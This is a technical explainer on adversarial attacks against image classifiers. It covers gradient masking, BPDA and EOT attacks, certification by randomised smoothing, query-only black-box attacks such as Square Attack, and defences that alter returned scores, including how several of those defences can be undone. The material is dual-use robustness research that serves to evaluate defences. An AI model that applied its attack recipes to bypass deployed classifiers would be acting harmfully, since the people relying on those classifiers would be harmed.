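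They also measured the standard deviation of the loss around an attacked image, which was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. The loss varied about six times as much with the codec as without it, but the similar values for low and high realism suggest that realism doesn't make the loss surface rougher.

Their other argument doesn't rule out masking. A long attack with a large budget of 16/255 reduces CRDR's accuracy to 1.30%. They reason that a larger budget doesn't affect masking, so the higher accuracy at smaller budgets must be genuine. But a gradient can be unreliable over short distances and still lead an attacker in roughly the right direction over longer ones, as with the sine function in the thermometer section.

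The biggest problem is that most of the results above come from attacks of only ten PGD steps. Räber and colleagues also ran longer attacks on 5,000 images, using direct gradients.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
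| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Under longer attacks at 8/255, high-realism CRDR loses almost three-quarters of its apparent robustness, and its accuracy is still falling at 400 steps, so the headline figure of 21.18% is much too high. Realism still has an effect at 4/255, where accuracy has almost levelled off and the high-realism version keeps 19.22%, compared with 7.68% for the less realistic version.

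The longer attacks also strengthen the argument from direct gradients. After 100 steps at 8/255, the U-Net attack left 26.64% accuracy, while direct gradients leave 8.86%. At 16/255, the U-Net attack left 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for ten steps with direct gradients and 2.54% for 100 steps. Räber and colleagues took the U-Net's advantage over the ten-step attack as a sign that masking increases at large budgets, but that advantage may come entirely from the number of steps.

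Other results suggest that CRDR masks its gradient slightly. In the ten-step attack, a derivative from a lower realism setting reduced accuracy to 21.18%, while the derivative at the defence's own setting left about 24%. The lower setting's derivative shouldn't work better if the defence's own derivative always gives the best direction. Räber and colleagues found something similar when they compressed an image repeatedly. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 67.92% when the attacker differentiated through all 50 rounds and 7.10% through only one. This overturned their earlier claim that repeated compression makes the defence stronger. Repeated CRDR was also easier to attack using gradients from fewer rounds, and they accept that some masking remains.

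A better surrogate than the U-Net may well exist. The U-Net was trained to minimise the average absolute difference from the codec's output, which encourages it to blur the texture that makes a codec realistic. It also learned to match the codec's output, whereas an attacker needs to know how that output changes when the input changes slightly. The study did not test MRIC against BPDA. It also left out diffusion-based codecs, which are the most realistic, because attacking them takes too much computation.

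To settle the question, researchers could re-attack the images that survive 400 steps at 8/255, using derivatives from lower realism settings and from a surrogate trained to predict the codec's response to small changes. Every attack would need the same number of steps and several random starts. Since nearly every image has an adversarial example at 16/255, they could also start from those examples and move back towards the original image while keeping the wrong label. If these attacks succeed on many of the surviving images and the gap between high and low realism closes, masking caused the gap. If they all level off at about the same accuracy and the gap remains, realism probably does leave fewer adversarial examples.

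Even then, the protection would be modest. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found that it lowered the accuracy of all 11. The best network's accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 70.66% without the codec and 66.76% with it.

### Two explanations for a failed attack

When PGD fails on an image, either an adversarial example exists within the budget and the attack missed it, or none exists. Both cases occurred in earlier sections with the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4). PGD missed an adversarial example when the logits were multiplied by 100, and there was none to find when the pixels were rounded to the nearest tenth. The attacker sees a gradient of zero in both cases.

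The accuracy that researchers measure under attack mixes the two:

$$A_{\text{attack}} = A_{\text{true}} + M$$

Here A_true is the share of images that are correctly classified and have no adversarial example within the budget, and M is the share that have an adversarial example the attack missed. A better attack can only lower M. For high-realism CRDR at 8/255, 390 more attack steps lowered M by 18 points, so M was at least 18 points after the first ten. For the original adversarially trained model, M was about three points in 2018, judging by AutoAttack. Diffusion purifiers that shrink changes to an image raise A_true, but their bad gradients also raise M.

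If a stronger attack succeeds, it shows that M was large. Showing that M is small requires a lower bound on A_true, which a failed attack doesn't provide.

### What a certificate can settle

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given distance alters the classifier's answer. For the two-pixel classifier, a change of at most ε per pixel lowers the margin by at most 70ε, so an image with a margin of 2 is safe up to ε = 2/70, or about 0.029. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the margin to 200 and its largest possible drop to 7,000ε, so the safe distance stays the same. The gradient has vanished, but the certificate still correctly gives no guarantee at ε = 0.03.

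Randomised smoothing extends this idea to classifiers that are too complicated to analyse directly. RobustBench cites a 2019 version by Cohen and colleagues as an exception to its suspicion of random defences, because it comes with a provable guarantee. The guarantee concerns the majority vote over noisy copies of the image. If the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p > ½, no change with an ℓ2 length below

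$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the vote is safe up to a distance of 0.58.

To prove this, consider all the ways a classifier could assign the winning label to a share p of the noisy images. An attacker who shifts the image by δ does the most damage if the labels change across a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In that worst case, the winning label's probability falls to

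$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. The proof doesn't use the classifier's gradient, so masking can't affect the result.

The share of images with a correct, certified answer, C, is a lower bound on A_true, so

$$C \le A_{\text{true}} \le A_{\text{attack}}, \qquad M \le A_{\text{attack}} - C$$

If the two bounds are close, the attack can't have missed much. A wide gap doesn't settle whether it did, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. Some researchers report both kinds of result for the same model. *LipShiFT* (2025), for example, presents a certified image classifier and also tests it with AutoAttack.

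Randomised smoothing can't settle the dispute about compression at 8/255 because its certified radius R is too small. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 12.2. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, and even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, R is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. To cover a distance of 12.2, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, over three times the full range of pixel values, and no classifier could recognise the image. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding distance is 1.74, so σ would have to be at least 0.46 even if every copy got the same label.

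The certificate also applies only to the classifier that takes the vote. A defender could put CRDR and the ResNet inside the smoothing procedure and certify the result over short distances, but this wouldn't prove anything about them without the added noise.

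## Services that return only scores or labels: estimating gradients from queries

Most of the attackers discussed so far had the classifier's weights. A company that offers a classifier over the internet can keep the weights secret. Some services return a score for every class, usually a probability, while others return only the top label. Either way, an attacker can change an image slightly, send it again and compare the answers. This takes many queries, which the company can count, charge for or limit.

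### Measuring slopes from scores

Suppose a service runs the two-pixel classifier and returns its two probabilities. The logarithm of their ratio is the margin z, so the attacker learns that z = 2 for the image (0.6, 0.4). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 gives z = 2.4, and raising the second instead gives z = 1.7. Dividing the changes in z by 0.01 gives 40 and −30, so the attacker has the exact gradient of the margin after three queries.

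This method, called finite differences, estimates the slope for the i-th pixel value as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+\mu e_i)-f(x)}{\mu}$$

where f is the quantity the attacker wants to change, μ is a small step and e_i changes only the i-th value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the whole gradient takes 3,073 queries, including one for the original image. If f is linear, the result is exact. Fewer queries can't always be enough, because a linear function has 3,072 unknown slopes and an unknown constant, and each score gives only one equation. A 224 × 224 photograph needs 150,529 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

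An attacker can also change every pixel value at once, in m random directions u drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

If f is linear with gradient a, each fraction equals a·u. The average of (a·u)u is a, because the entries of u are independent and have variance 1.

For other functions, the estimator's mean is the gradient of a smoothed loss, f_μ(x) = E[f(x + μu)], which averages f over a Gaussian cloud around the image. To see this, write y = x + μu, so that

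$$f_\mu(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\mu^d}\int f(y)\,e^{-\lVert y-x\rVert^2/2\mu^2}\,dy$$

Only the exponential depends on x, and differentiating it multiplies the integrand by (y − x)/μ², which is u/μ. Therefore

$$\nabla f_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x+\mu u)}{\mu}u\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}u\right]$$

The second equality holds because u averages to zero, so subtracting f(x) doesn't change the mean. It does greatly reduce the noise.

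The function f doesn't have to be differentiable. If a service rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, a tiny μ usually gives a slope of zero. But with μ = 0.05, the smoothed rounding function has a slope within 1.5% of 1 everywhere.

Estimating the gradient from random directions still takes many queries. For a linear function whose gradient has length 1, the random part of a single estimate has a squared length of d + 1. The alignment formula for noisy gradients, 1/√(1 + r²/k), gives a cosine of about 0.18 for 100 directions on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.71 for 3,072. Measuring 100 randomly chosen pixel values would do about as well as 100 random directions. To use fewer queries, an attacker has to make assumptions about the image or the network.

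### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, saved queries by not estimating the gradient at all. Their method is a random search:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value changed by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε, using one sign for each colour channel.
3. Query the service, and keep the square if the correct class's lead falls.
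4. Repeat with new squares, which shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes.

On a 224 × 224 photograph, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Every query tests a possible adversarial example that uses nearly the whole perturbation budget, whereas a gradient-estimation attack uses most queries to estimate the gradient.

The squares suit convolutional networks because their filters take weighted sums over small regions. A patch of one colour can shift such a sum a lot, while changes with random signs partly cancel out. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on an undefended ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

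| Attack | Mean queries per success | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits (estimates the gradient, reusing earlier estimates) | 727 | 136 |
| SignHunter (searches for the gradient's signs) | 129 | 39 |
| Random search, scattered pixels with independent signs | 401 | 48 |
| Random search, squares with independent signs | 153 | 15 |
| Square Attack | 73 | 11 |

On another network, VGG-16, the median was 1, so the stripes alone fooled it at least half the time.

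These figures are for undefended networks and a fairly large budget. Against the original adversarially trained MNIST model, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries in each of 50 restarts, or up to a million queries per image. The model's accuracy under this attack was 88.25%, almost the same as the 88.13% under the best white-box attack.

When gradients are masked, an attacker can sometimes do better with a model's scores than with its weights. For example, an MNIST model trained against ℓ∞ changes has gradients that are misleading for an ℓ2 attack. With ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5, the gradient-based attack PGD left 36.0% accuracy after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack, which uses only scores, left 2.4% with 10,000 queries.

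### Attacks that see only labels

If a service returns only labels, small changes to a correctly classified image usually leave the label unchanged. A label-only attack therefore tends to start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which may look very different from the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

For the two-pixel classifier, the attacker could start at (0.4, 0.6), which has a margin of −12, and test the midpoint between this image and (0.6, 0.4). If the midpoint gets the wrong label, it replaces (0.4, 0.6) in the next test. Otherwise, it replaces (0.6, 0.4). Ten such queries locate the boundary to within 0.0002 per pixel. The wrong label begins at a change of about 0.0286 per pixel, which is within the usual budget of 0.03.

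With more pixels, the attacker also has to find the best place on the boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, makes small random changes at the boundary and records whether each gives the wrong label. It then flips the sign of the changes that gave the right label and averages them all to estimate the direction in which the wrong class gains most.

At this point, if the boundary is flat, an attacker with only labels needs only about 57% more directions than one with scores to get the same alignment. The squared noise in each estimate is about πd/2 times the squared signal with labels, compared with about d with scores. Starting far from the original image and returning to the boundary after every move adds more queries than this. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, put the total at thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the best attacks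 that use scores.

### Noise on the scores

Several defences add noise to the input, the network's internal features or the logits. The noise makes finite-difference estimates inaccurate because the attacker divides a small difference between two readings by a small step. Suppose each returned margin has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two readings then differ by about 0.14 by chance, so a slope measured over a step of 0.01 has an error of about 14, compared with a true slope of 40.

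Averaging 100 readings at each point, the same idea as EOT, reduces the error to 1.4. A step of 0.1 gives the same reduction without extra queries if the function is nearly linear over that distance. Noise still helps the defender when the number of queries is limited, because an attacker who queries each image ten times can test only a tenth as many images.

Dashtbani and colleagues' defence multiplies all the logits by the same random number, which changes the scores but never the label. They tested it against averaging and found that it hindered the attacker more than other random defences did. But an attacker who knows the rule can cancel the random number without averaging. For example, if the logits are 6, 4 and 1, the top class leads the others by 2 and 5. The ratio of these gaps is 0.4 whatever the multiplier, and it reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie. The attacker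 can calculate this ratio from the logarithms of the returned probabilities if the service returns enough digits.

### Reshaping the scores by a fixed rule

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), published in 2022, changes the scores without randomness. Its linear version divides the range of possible margins into intervals and reverses the slope within each one. With intervals of length 6, it reports a true margin of 2 as 4 and a true margin of 1 as 5. An attacker who makes progress by lowering the true margin from 2 to 1 therefore sees the reported margin rise and rejects the change.

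An attacker's obvious response is to accept changes that make the reported margin worse. A second version of AAA uses a sine-like curve, which rises in some places and falls in others. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked it with Pendulum, which reverses direction whenever the search has stalled for a set number of steps. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used nearly the same tactic in *Dashed Line Defense*. They ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended network had classified correctly. The table shows the remaining accuracy of one network, RegNet-Y.

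| Defence | Standard search | Reversing when stuck | Sometimes accepting worse scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| Noise on the input, standard deviation 0.02 | 53.8% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| AAA, linear | 79.9% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| AAA, sine | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

Fu and colleagues' own method, the Dashed Line Defense, switches between two lines, one rising and one falling, within each interval. They argue that an attacker can't tell which line a reported score came from, and so can't rely on either lowering or raising it.

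Their lowest figure for it, 66.3%, comes from simulated annealing, which accepts some worse scores at random, but less often as the search goes on. This attack is weak, since it leaves even the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness.

An attacker who knows the rule can also undo it. With the published settings, the rising line in the first interval is 1.8 + 0.7z and the falling one is 1.8 − 0.3z, where z is the true margin. A reported margin above 1.8 in this interval must therefore come from the rising line, and one below 1.8 from the falling line. The attacker can then solve for z, so a reported 3.9 gives a true margin of 3.0 and a reported 1.02 gives 2.6. The other intervals work the same way, so a single query gives the true margin even if the defence chooses between the lines at random. None of the four tactics that Fu and colleagues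 tested recovers the margin this way.

### The Gradient Confusion Defense

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) describes the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which is harder to undo. GCD also returns altered scores with the same top label, but it uses the network's derivatives to decide how to alter them.

Let f be the gap between the two highest true probabilities, and f̃ the same gap in the returned probabilities. The defence looks for returned scores ỹ that solve

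$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\,\nabla_x\tilde f(x)\big\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \hat y-\tilde y\rVert_1\le\xi$$

where ŷ is the true probability vector and ξ limits the total change, which they set to 0.5. For two classes, this would allow the service to report probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 as 0.63 and 0.37. A negative inner product would mean that lowering the reported gap tends to raise the true one.

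The defence can't solve for the returned scores directly, because each score depends on the gradient the defence is meant to control. Javeri and colleagues instead assume that the true and altered logits respond to the image in the same way, because their values are close. They then choose scores whose gradient, under this assumption, points as far as possible from the true one. The assumption is awkward because two functions can have close values and very different slopes, and the defence relies on this to mislead the attacker.

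The defence also changes scores more than its stated limit allows. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the total change averaged 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling and 0.28 for AAA. A likely cause is that the defence rescales the scores to sum to 1 after solving the problem.

### Results and the main theorem

Javeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per image. The table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

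| Defence | Square Attack | Mean queries per success | SignHunter | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 112 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Noise on the input | 80.5% | 179 | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Noise on the logits | 64.1% | 114 | 38.8% | 47.7% |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 91 | 21.1% | 25.1% |
| AAA, sine | 43.4% | 82 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| GCD | 30.7% | 11 | 14.5% | 28.1% |

GCD did best against two of these three attacks and didn't reduce accuracy on clean images. Its advantage was less consistent on ImageNet, where Square Attack on a vision transformer succeeded 33.8% of the time against GCD and 26.7% against AAA.

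Their main theorem concerns attackers who estimate gradients by querying a service that returns the true loss with probability p and the altered loss otherwise. It gives an upper limit on the average size of the true gradient during the attack, and a smaller gradient means the attacker is closer to a minimum. The limit is looser when the true and altered gradients oppose each other, so the attacker needs more steps for the same guarantee.

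Javeri and colleagues describe this as proof that GCD slows attacks. That claim is too strong, because a looser upper limit weakens the attacker's guarantee without necessarily slowing the attack. The actual defence also always returns altered scores, so p = 0 and the inequality no longer contains the size of the true gradient.

The angles they report between the true and altered gradients run from 24.5° to 84.4° on ImageNet and average 25° to 28° on CIFAR-10, so their measurements don't show opposing gradients either. At 28°, a small step along the altered gradient makes 88% as much progress as an equal step along the true one. A second theorem shows that, for very small steps, random search makes the wrong decision about a change with a probability of at least the angle divided by 180°, which is about 16% at 28°.

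A slowdown this small can't explain why Square Attack's success rate falls from 99.4% to 30.7%. Successful attacks on GCD took 11 queries on average, so at most about one in nine can have taken 100 or more. Successes should have come later if the defence only slowed the search, so the search seems to either succeed almost immediately or get stuck. Square Attack keeps the lowest gap found so far, so one misleadingly low score could make it reject every later improvement. Restarting with new stripes would be a simple way to test this.

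### Why averaging doesn't remove a fixed bias

Suppose the service returns f(x) + b(x), where b is a fixed function. Ten identical queries return the same number ten times, and their average still contains b(x). If the attacker averages over many random directions, the estimate approaches

$$\nabla f_\mu(x) + \nabla b_\mu(x)$$

Averaging over more directions reduces the sampling noise but not the second term. A larger μ can shrink that term if b rises and falls quickly around the image, because the smoothing averages over these changes. It helps much less if b slopes the same way over a wide area.

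Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks against GCD on the vision transformer. Averaging ten answers per image succeeded 24.0% of the time and the Pendulum attack 30.1%, both below the ordinary Square Attack's 33.8%. Averaging did worse than the Square Attack because GCD isn't random, so nine out of every ten queries are wasted.

They compare defences by the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, which gives 30.1% for GCD, 36.2% for random logit scaling and 40.5% for AAA. Including the ordinary attack raises GCD's figure to 33.8% and reduces its lead over random scaling to 2.4 points, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 images.

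The limit of 1,000 queries also matters. Athalye and colleagues argued that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations isn't meaningful. Their argument is less convincing for a service that can block heavy users, but 1,000 queries is still only a tenth of the limit in the original Square Attack tests.

### Attacks that ignore the altered scores

GCD returns the same label as the undefended classifier for every image, so a label-only attack gets the same answers with or without the defence and succeeds just as often. Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues say the same of their own defences. No defence that leaves the labels unchanged can be more robust than a service that returns only labels, since the attacker can ignore the scores. At best, such a defence forces the attacker to use thousands of queries instead of dozens.

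Transfer attacks, which had already exposed weaknesses in distilled networks and thermometer encoding, don't use the scores either. An attacker needs only one query to check whether an example from a substitute model works. GCD doesn't change any labels, so it can't change how often such examples transfer.

An attacker can also combine substitutes with queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe earlier work that restricts the gradient estimate to combinations of the substitutes' gradients. With ten substitutes, finite differences would take 11 queries instead of 3,073, but training the substitutes can take a lot of resources, and combinations of their gradients may not include the best direction.

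An attacker gains less from learning GCD's rule than from learning the Dashed Line Defense's, because GCD changes the scores using derivatives that only the service can compute, though an attacker could estimate them from a substitute model. On ImageNet, GCD adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores before rescaling, so the ratios among the other 980 stay correct, but these ratios don't directly show how far ahead the top class is. Javeri and colleagues didn't test a label-only attack, a transfer attack or an attack that uses GCD's rule.

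### The local intrinsic dimensionality detector

An attacker who has the weights may also do better by ignoring the defence. One method in the 2018 survey tries to detect adversarial examples using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how an input's distances to its neighbours are spread out. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest images in a batch of clean ones, then

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

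Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of about 1.4, while the nearly equal distances 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. Adversarial examples from existing attacks tended to have higher LID, so the detector measures it at each layer of the network and uses a simple classifier to flag suspicious combinations of values.

The LID defence's designers tried to evade it by adding a penalty for high LID to the attack's loss, but the attack never succeeded. The LID formula is differentiable, but its gradient accounts only for the distances to the image's current neighbours. As the image changes, other images become its neighbours and the old gradient stops being useful. The same happens to CrossMax's gradient when a different predictor determines the output.

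Athalye and colleagues left the detector out of the attack. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on the original classifier, which means they kept going after the label changed until the wrong class was well ahead. With a budget of 0.015, these examples reduced accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of clean images. (The survey's summary table gives 5% accuracy at 0.031. A larger budget should not leave higher accuracy, so the two figures probably come from different tests.)

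The attack therefore needed no knowledge of the detector, including its gradient. Athalye and colleagues suggest that a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a general property of adversarial examples.

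## What the three attacks have in common

The attack on the local intrinsic dimensionality detector left the detector out. Most attacks on other defences replaced a missing or misleading gradient with another direction. The table shows what made each replacement possible.

| Case | What obstructed the gradient | What the attacker relied on | Direction used instead | Where this fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
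| Thermometer encoding, JPEG | Steps with no useful derivative | A smooth function can imitate the step | Gradient through the stand-in (BPDA) | The identity is a poor stand-in for steps that change images a lot |
| Random resizing, BaRT | A new random draw for each prediction | The answer is the same under most draws | Average of many gradients (EOT) | Averaging couldn't correct BaRT's inaccurate stand-ins |
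| Defense-GAN | A search of 200 steps | Generated images should pass through unchanged | Gradient with respect to the latent code (reparameterisation) | The real search changed the images, so the attacker had to add noise |
| DiffPure | Long computation and changing noise | A shorter copy reacts to small changes in a similar way | Gradient through the copy, averaged over draws | About 46% accuracy remained |
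| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Randomness, and a rule that switches between predictors | Lowering the predictors' average also lowers the combined score | Gradient of a plain average, over many draws | The published attack exceeded its budget |
| Learned compression | The codec's derivative | The rebuilt image resembles the input | Identity or a trained imitation | For realistic codecs, the real derivative worked better |
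| Adversarial training | Nothing | No replacement needed | The network's own gradient | Up to about 74% accuracy remained |
| Services that alter their scores | Secret weights and misleading scores | The scores or labels still depend on the image | Differences between queries | Averaging doesn't remove a fixed error |

BPDA needs a step that the attacker can imitate, EOT needs a stable average, and reparameterisation needs inputs that the defence does not change. When its requirement is met, each attack is likely to follow a direction within 90 degrees of the one that raises the defended model's loss fastest.

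### How accurate a direction has to be

Let J be the defended model's loss, and let d be a direction of length 1 at an angle θ to the gradient ∇J. Suppose that moving the image a distance s changes the gradient by at most Ls. The slope along d starts at ‖∇J‖cos θ, so after a distance s it is at least ‖∇J‖cos θ − Ls. Adding up these slopes over a step of size η gives a standard result from optimisation theory:

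$$J(x+\eta d)-J(x)\ \ge\ \eta\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert\cos\theta-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever cos θ is positive and η is smaller than 2‖∇J‖cos θ/L. So a short enough step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the gradient raises the loss. This is why slightly inaccurate gradients were still useful in BPDA, as Athalye and colleagues observed.

The best guaranteed increase is ‖∇J‖²cos²θ/(2L), so halving the cosine cuts the guaranteed increase to a quarter. In the two-pixel classifier, whose margin is 40x₁ − 30x₂ − 10, the margin falls fastest along (−0.8, 0.6). From (0.6, 0.4), the attacker reaches the decision boundary by moving 0.04 in that direction. Darkening only the first pixel has a cosine of 0.8 and requires a distance of 0.05. Darkening both pixels equally has a cosine of 0.14 and requires a distance of 0.28, far more than the usual budget.

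A positive cosine with the gradient is therefore a very weak requirement. Half of all random directions meet it, but in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about ±1/√3072, or ±0.018. If the loss is nearly linear, an attacker who moves in a random direction with a positive cosine typically has to go about 55 times as far as one who follows the gradient to raise the loss by the same amount.

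Repeated steps can make up for a low cosine if their errors differ. If the gradient stays the same and the errors are independent, the errors of K steps average out like those of K random draws, so the alignment formula for EOT, 1/√(1 + r²/K), applies with r = tan θ. With a cosine of 0.1 per step, the total change has a cosine of 0.71 after 100 steps and 0.95 after 1,000. If every step has the same error, the cosine stays at 0.1 however many steps the attack takes. This is why many small steps could often replace EOT against random defences, while more draws couldn't make the attack that used BaRT's stand-ins succeed.

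The cosine suits an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every pixel can move by the full ε, so the increase in loss depends on how many of the signs are right, weighted by the size of each pixel's gradient. If the correct signs carry 60% of the total weight, an attack on a nearly linear loss achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the largest possible increase.

### The same calculation for all three attacks

For BPDA, write the defended loss as ℓ(g(x)), where g is the defence's preprocessing step and ℓ is the classifier's loss. Let v be the gradient of ℓ at the processed image, and suppose that a small change δ to the input changes the output of g by about Aδ, where A is a matrix. The loss then changes by v·Aδ. BPDA with the identity moves the input along v itself, so the slope is proportional to

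$$v^\top A\,v$$

vᵀAv is positive if moving the input along v also moves the output at least partly along v. For fine rounding, A is close to the identity when measured over a long enough distance. For projection onto a flat surface, vᵀAv is the squared length of the part of v that lies in the surface, so it can't be negative.

Denoising has a similar property. Liu and Wei use Tweedie's formula, which expresses the average clean image behind a noisy one through the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images. The derivative of this average is the covariance matrix of the possible clean images divided by the variance of the noise. For any covariance matrix A, vᵀAv is never negative, so replacing the derivative of one ideal denoising step with the identity never gives a direction that decreases the loss to first order, provided the noise is known. But a diffusion purifier chains many steps,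 and a product of such matrices can lose this property.

The identity would fail as a stand-in for a defence that swapped the two pixels of the toy image. With v = (−0.8, 0.6), the swapped gradient is (0.6, −0.8), and the cosine between them is −0.96. An attacker using the identity would make the classifier more confident in the right answer. Swapping has an exact derivative, so BPDA isn't needed here, but the example shows that a stand-in has to carry a change in each input pixel to the right output pixel. BaRT's small stand-in networks couldn't do this for large crops.

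For EOT, let gᵢ be the gradient under the i-th random draw and ḡ the average over all draws. The average slope along ḡ is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\bar g\cdot g_i\big]=\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$$

which is positive unless the gradients cancel out exactly. The slope can still be negative for some draws, and it can be small for all of them if the gradients point in very different directions.

For reparameterisation, the attacker moves the latent code z along Hᵀv, where H is the derivative of h and v is the classifier's gradient at h(z). The image then moves along HHᵀv, and the slope of the loss is

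$$v^\top HH^\top v=\lVert H^\top v\rVert^2$$

This can't be negative either. It equals the slope of the defended loss only if the defence returns the new image unchanged, which Defense-GAN's actual search often failed to do. It is zero if no small change to the code moves the image in a direction that affects the classifier's loss.

These calculations give the sign of the slope for very short steps. Whether the attack succeeds within its budget depends on how large the slope is and how long it lasts.

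### Smoothing at a chosen scale

The inequality doesn't apply to rounding directly, because the loss jumps and no finite L exists. It does apply to the smoothed loss

$$J_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[J(x+\sigma u)\big]$$

where u is standard Gaussian noise. This is the function whose gradient an attacker estimates when querying a service in random directions.

To find L for the smoothed loss, take any direction of length 1 and let w be the component of u along it. Differentiating the Gaussian density twice gives a second derivative of

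$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x+\sigma u)(w^2-1)\big]$$

Suppose J always lies between 0 and B. If J is the probability of a wrong answer, for example, B is 1. The expression is largest when J equals B wherever w² is above 1 and 0 everywhere else, which gives about 0.48B/σ². So L is at most this value, however many jumps the original loss has.

The choice of σ matters. The table shows the slope of a function that rounds to the nearest tenth after smoothing at three scales.

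| Standard deviation of the noise | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 3.99 |
| 0.03 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

With noise of size 0.01, the smoothed function is still a staircase, and most pixels give the attacker almost no signal. At 0.05, it is nearly a straight line, but that much noise on every pixel may also change the classifier's input too much, and the average is then taken over images that the attacker can't use. BPDA avoids this because it effectively smooths only the rounding step and still runs the classifier on the real rounded image.

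A higher smoothed loss doesn't guarantee a higher loss at the image itself, since the image may still be on the same step. So the attacker has to check each candidate on the real model, as BPDA does in its forward pass.

Smoothing also applies to functions that have a derivative almost everywhere but change too abruptly for it to be useful. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, and therefore the gradient. Its designers intended this to mask the gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* lists this defence among those where a different optimisation method helped the attack. For losses that are difficult to differentiate, it recommends attacks that use only the model's scores or labels.

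### The spherical-cap model

Liu and Wei turn alignment into a prediction about which attacks succeed. Suppose that moving an image along an adversarial direction crosses the decision boundary at a distance γ. If changes perpendicular to this direction have no effect, a change of length ε succeeds exactly when

$$\cos\theta>\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}$$

The successful directions form a cap on a sphere, centred on the adversarial direction. For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4), γ is 0.04. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, the cosine between the attacker's direction and the adversarial direction must be above 0.8, so the two must be within 37 degrees of each other.

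The model assumes that adversarial directions are rare enough that a random perpendicular change hardly affects the logits, and that moving along an adversarial direction crosses the boundary exactly once. Liu and Wei support the first assumption by pointing out that training a classifier on random noise doesn't make it meaningfully robust to adversarial examples.

They tested the model on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. For each of 1,000 test images, they found an adversarial direction with PGD, drew 100 random directions, and mixed the two kinds in different proportions while keeping the length of the change constant. Under the model, accuracy should stay high as α, the weight on the adversarial direction, rises from 0, then drop suddenly at the edge of the cap.

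Accuracy dropped quickly, falling on average from 75% to 25% while α rose by about 0.11. Liu and Wei take this as support for the model, but a true cap should have a sharper edge. The only variation would come from the random directions' own small cosines, and a rough calculation suggests that the same drop would then happen while α rose by 0.02 or less. The wider transition suggests that other directions matter too, or that the boundary is curved.

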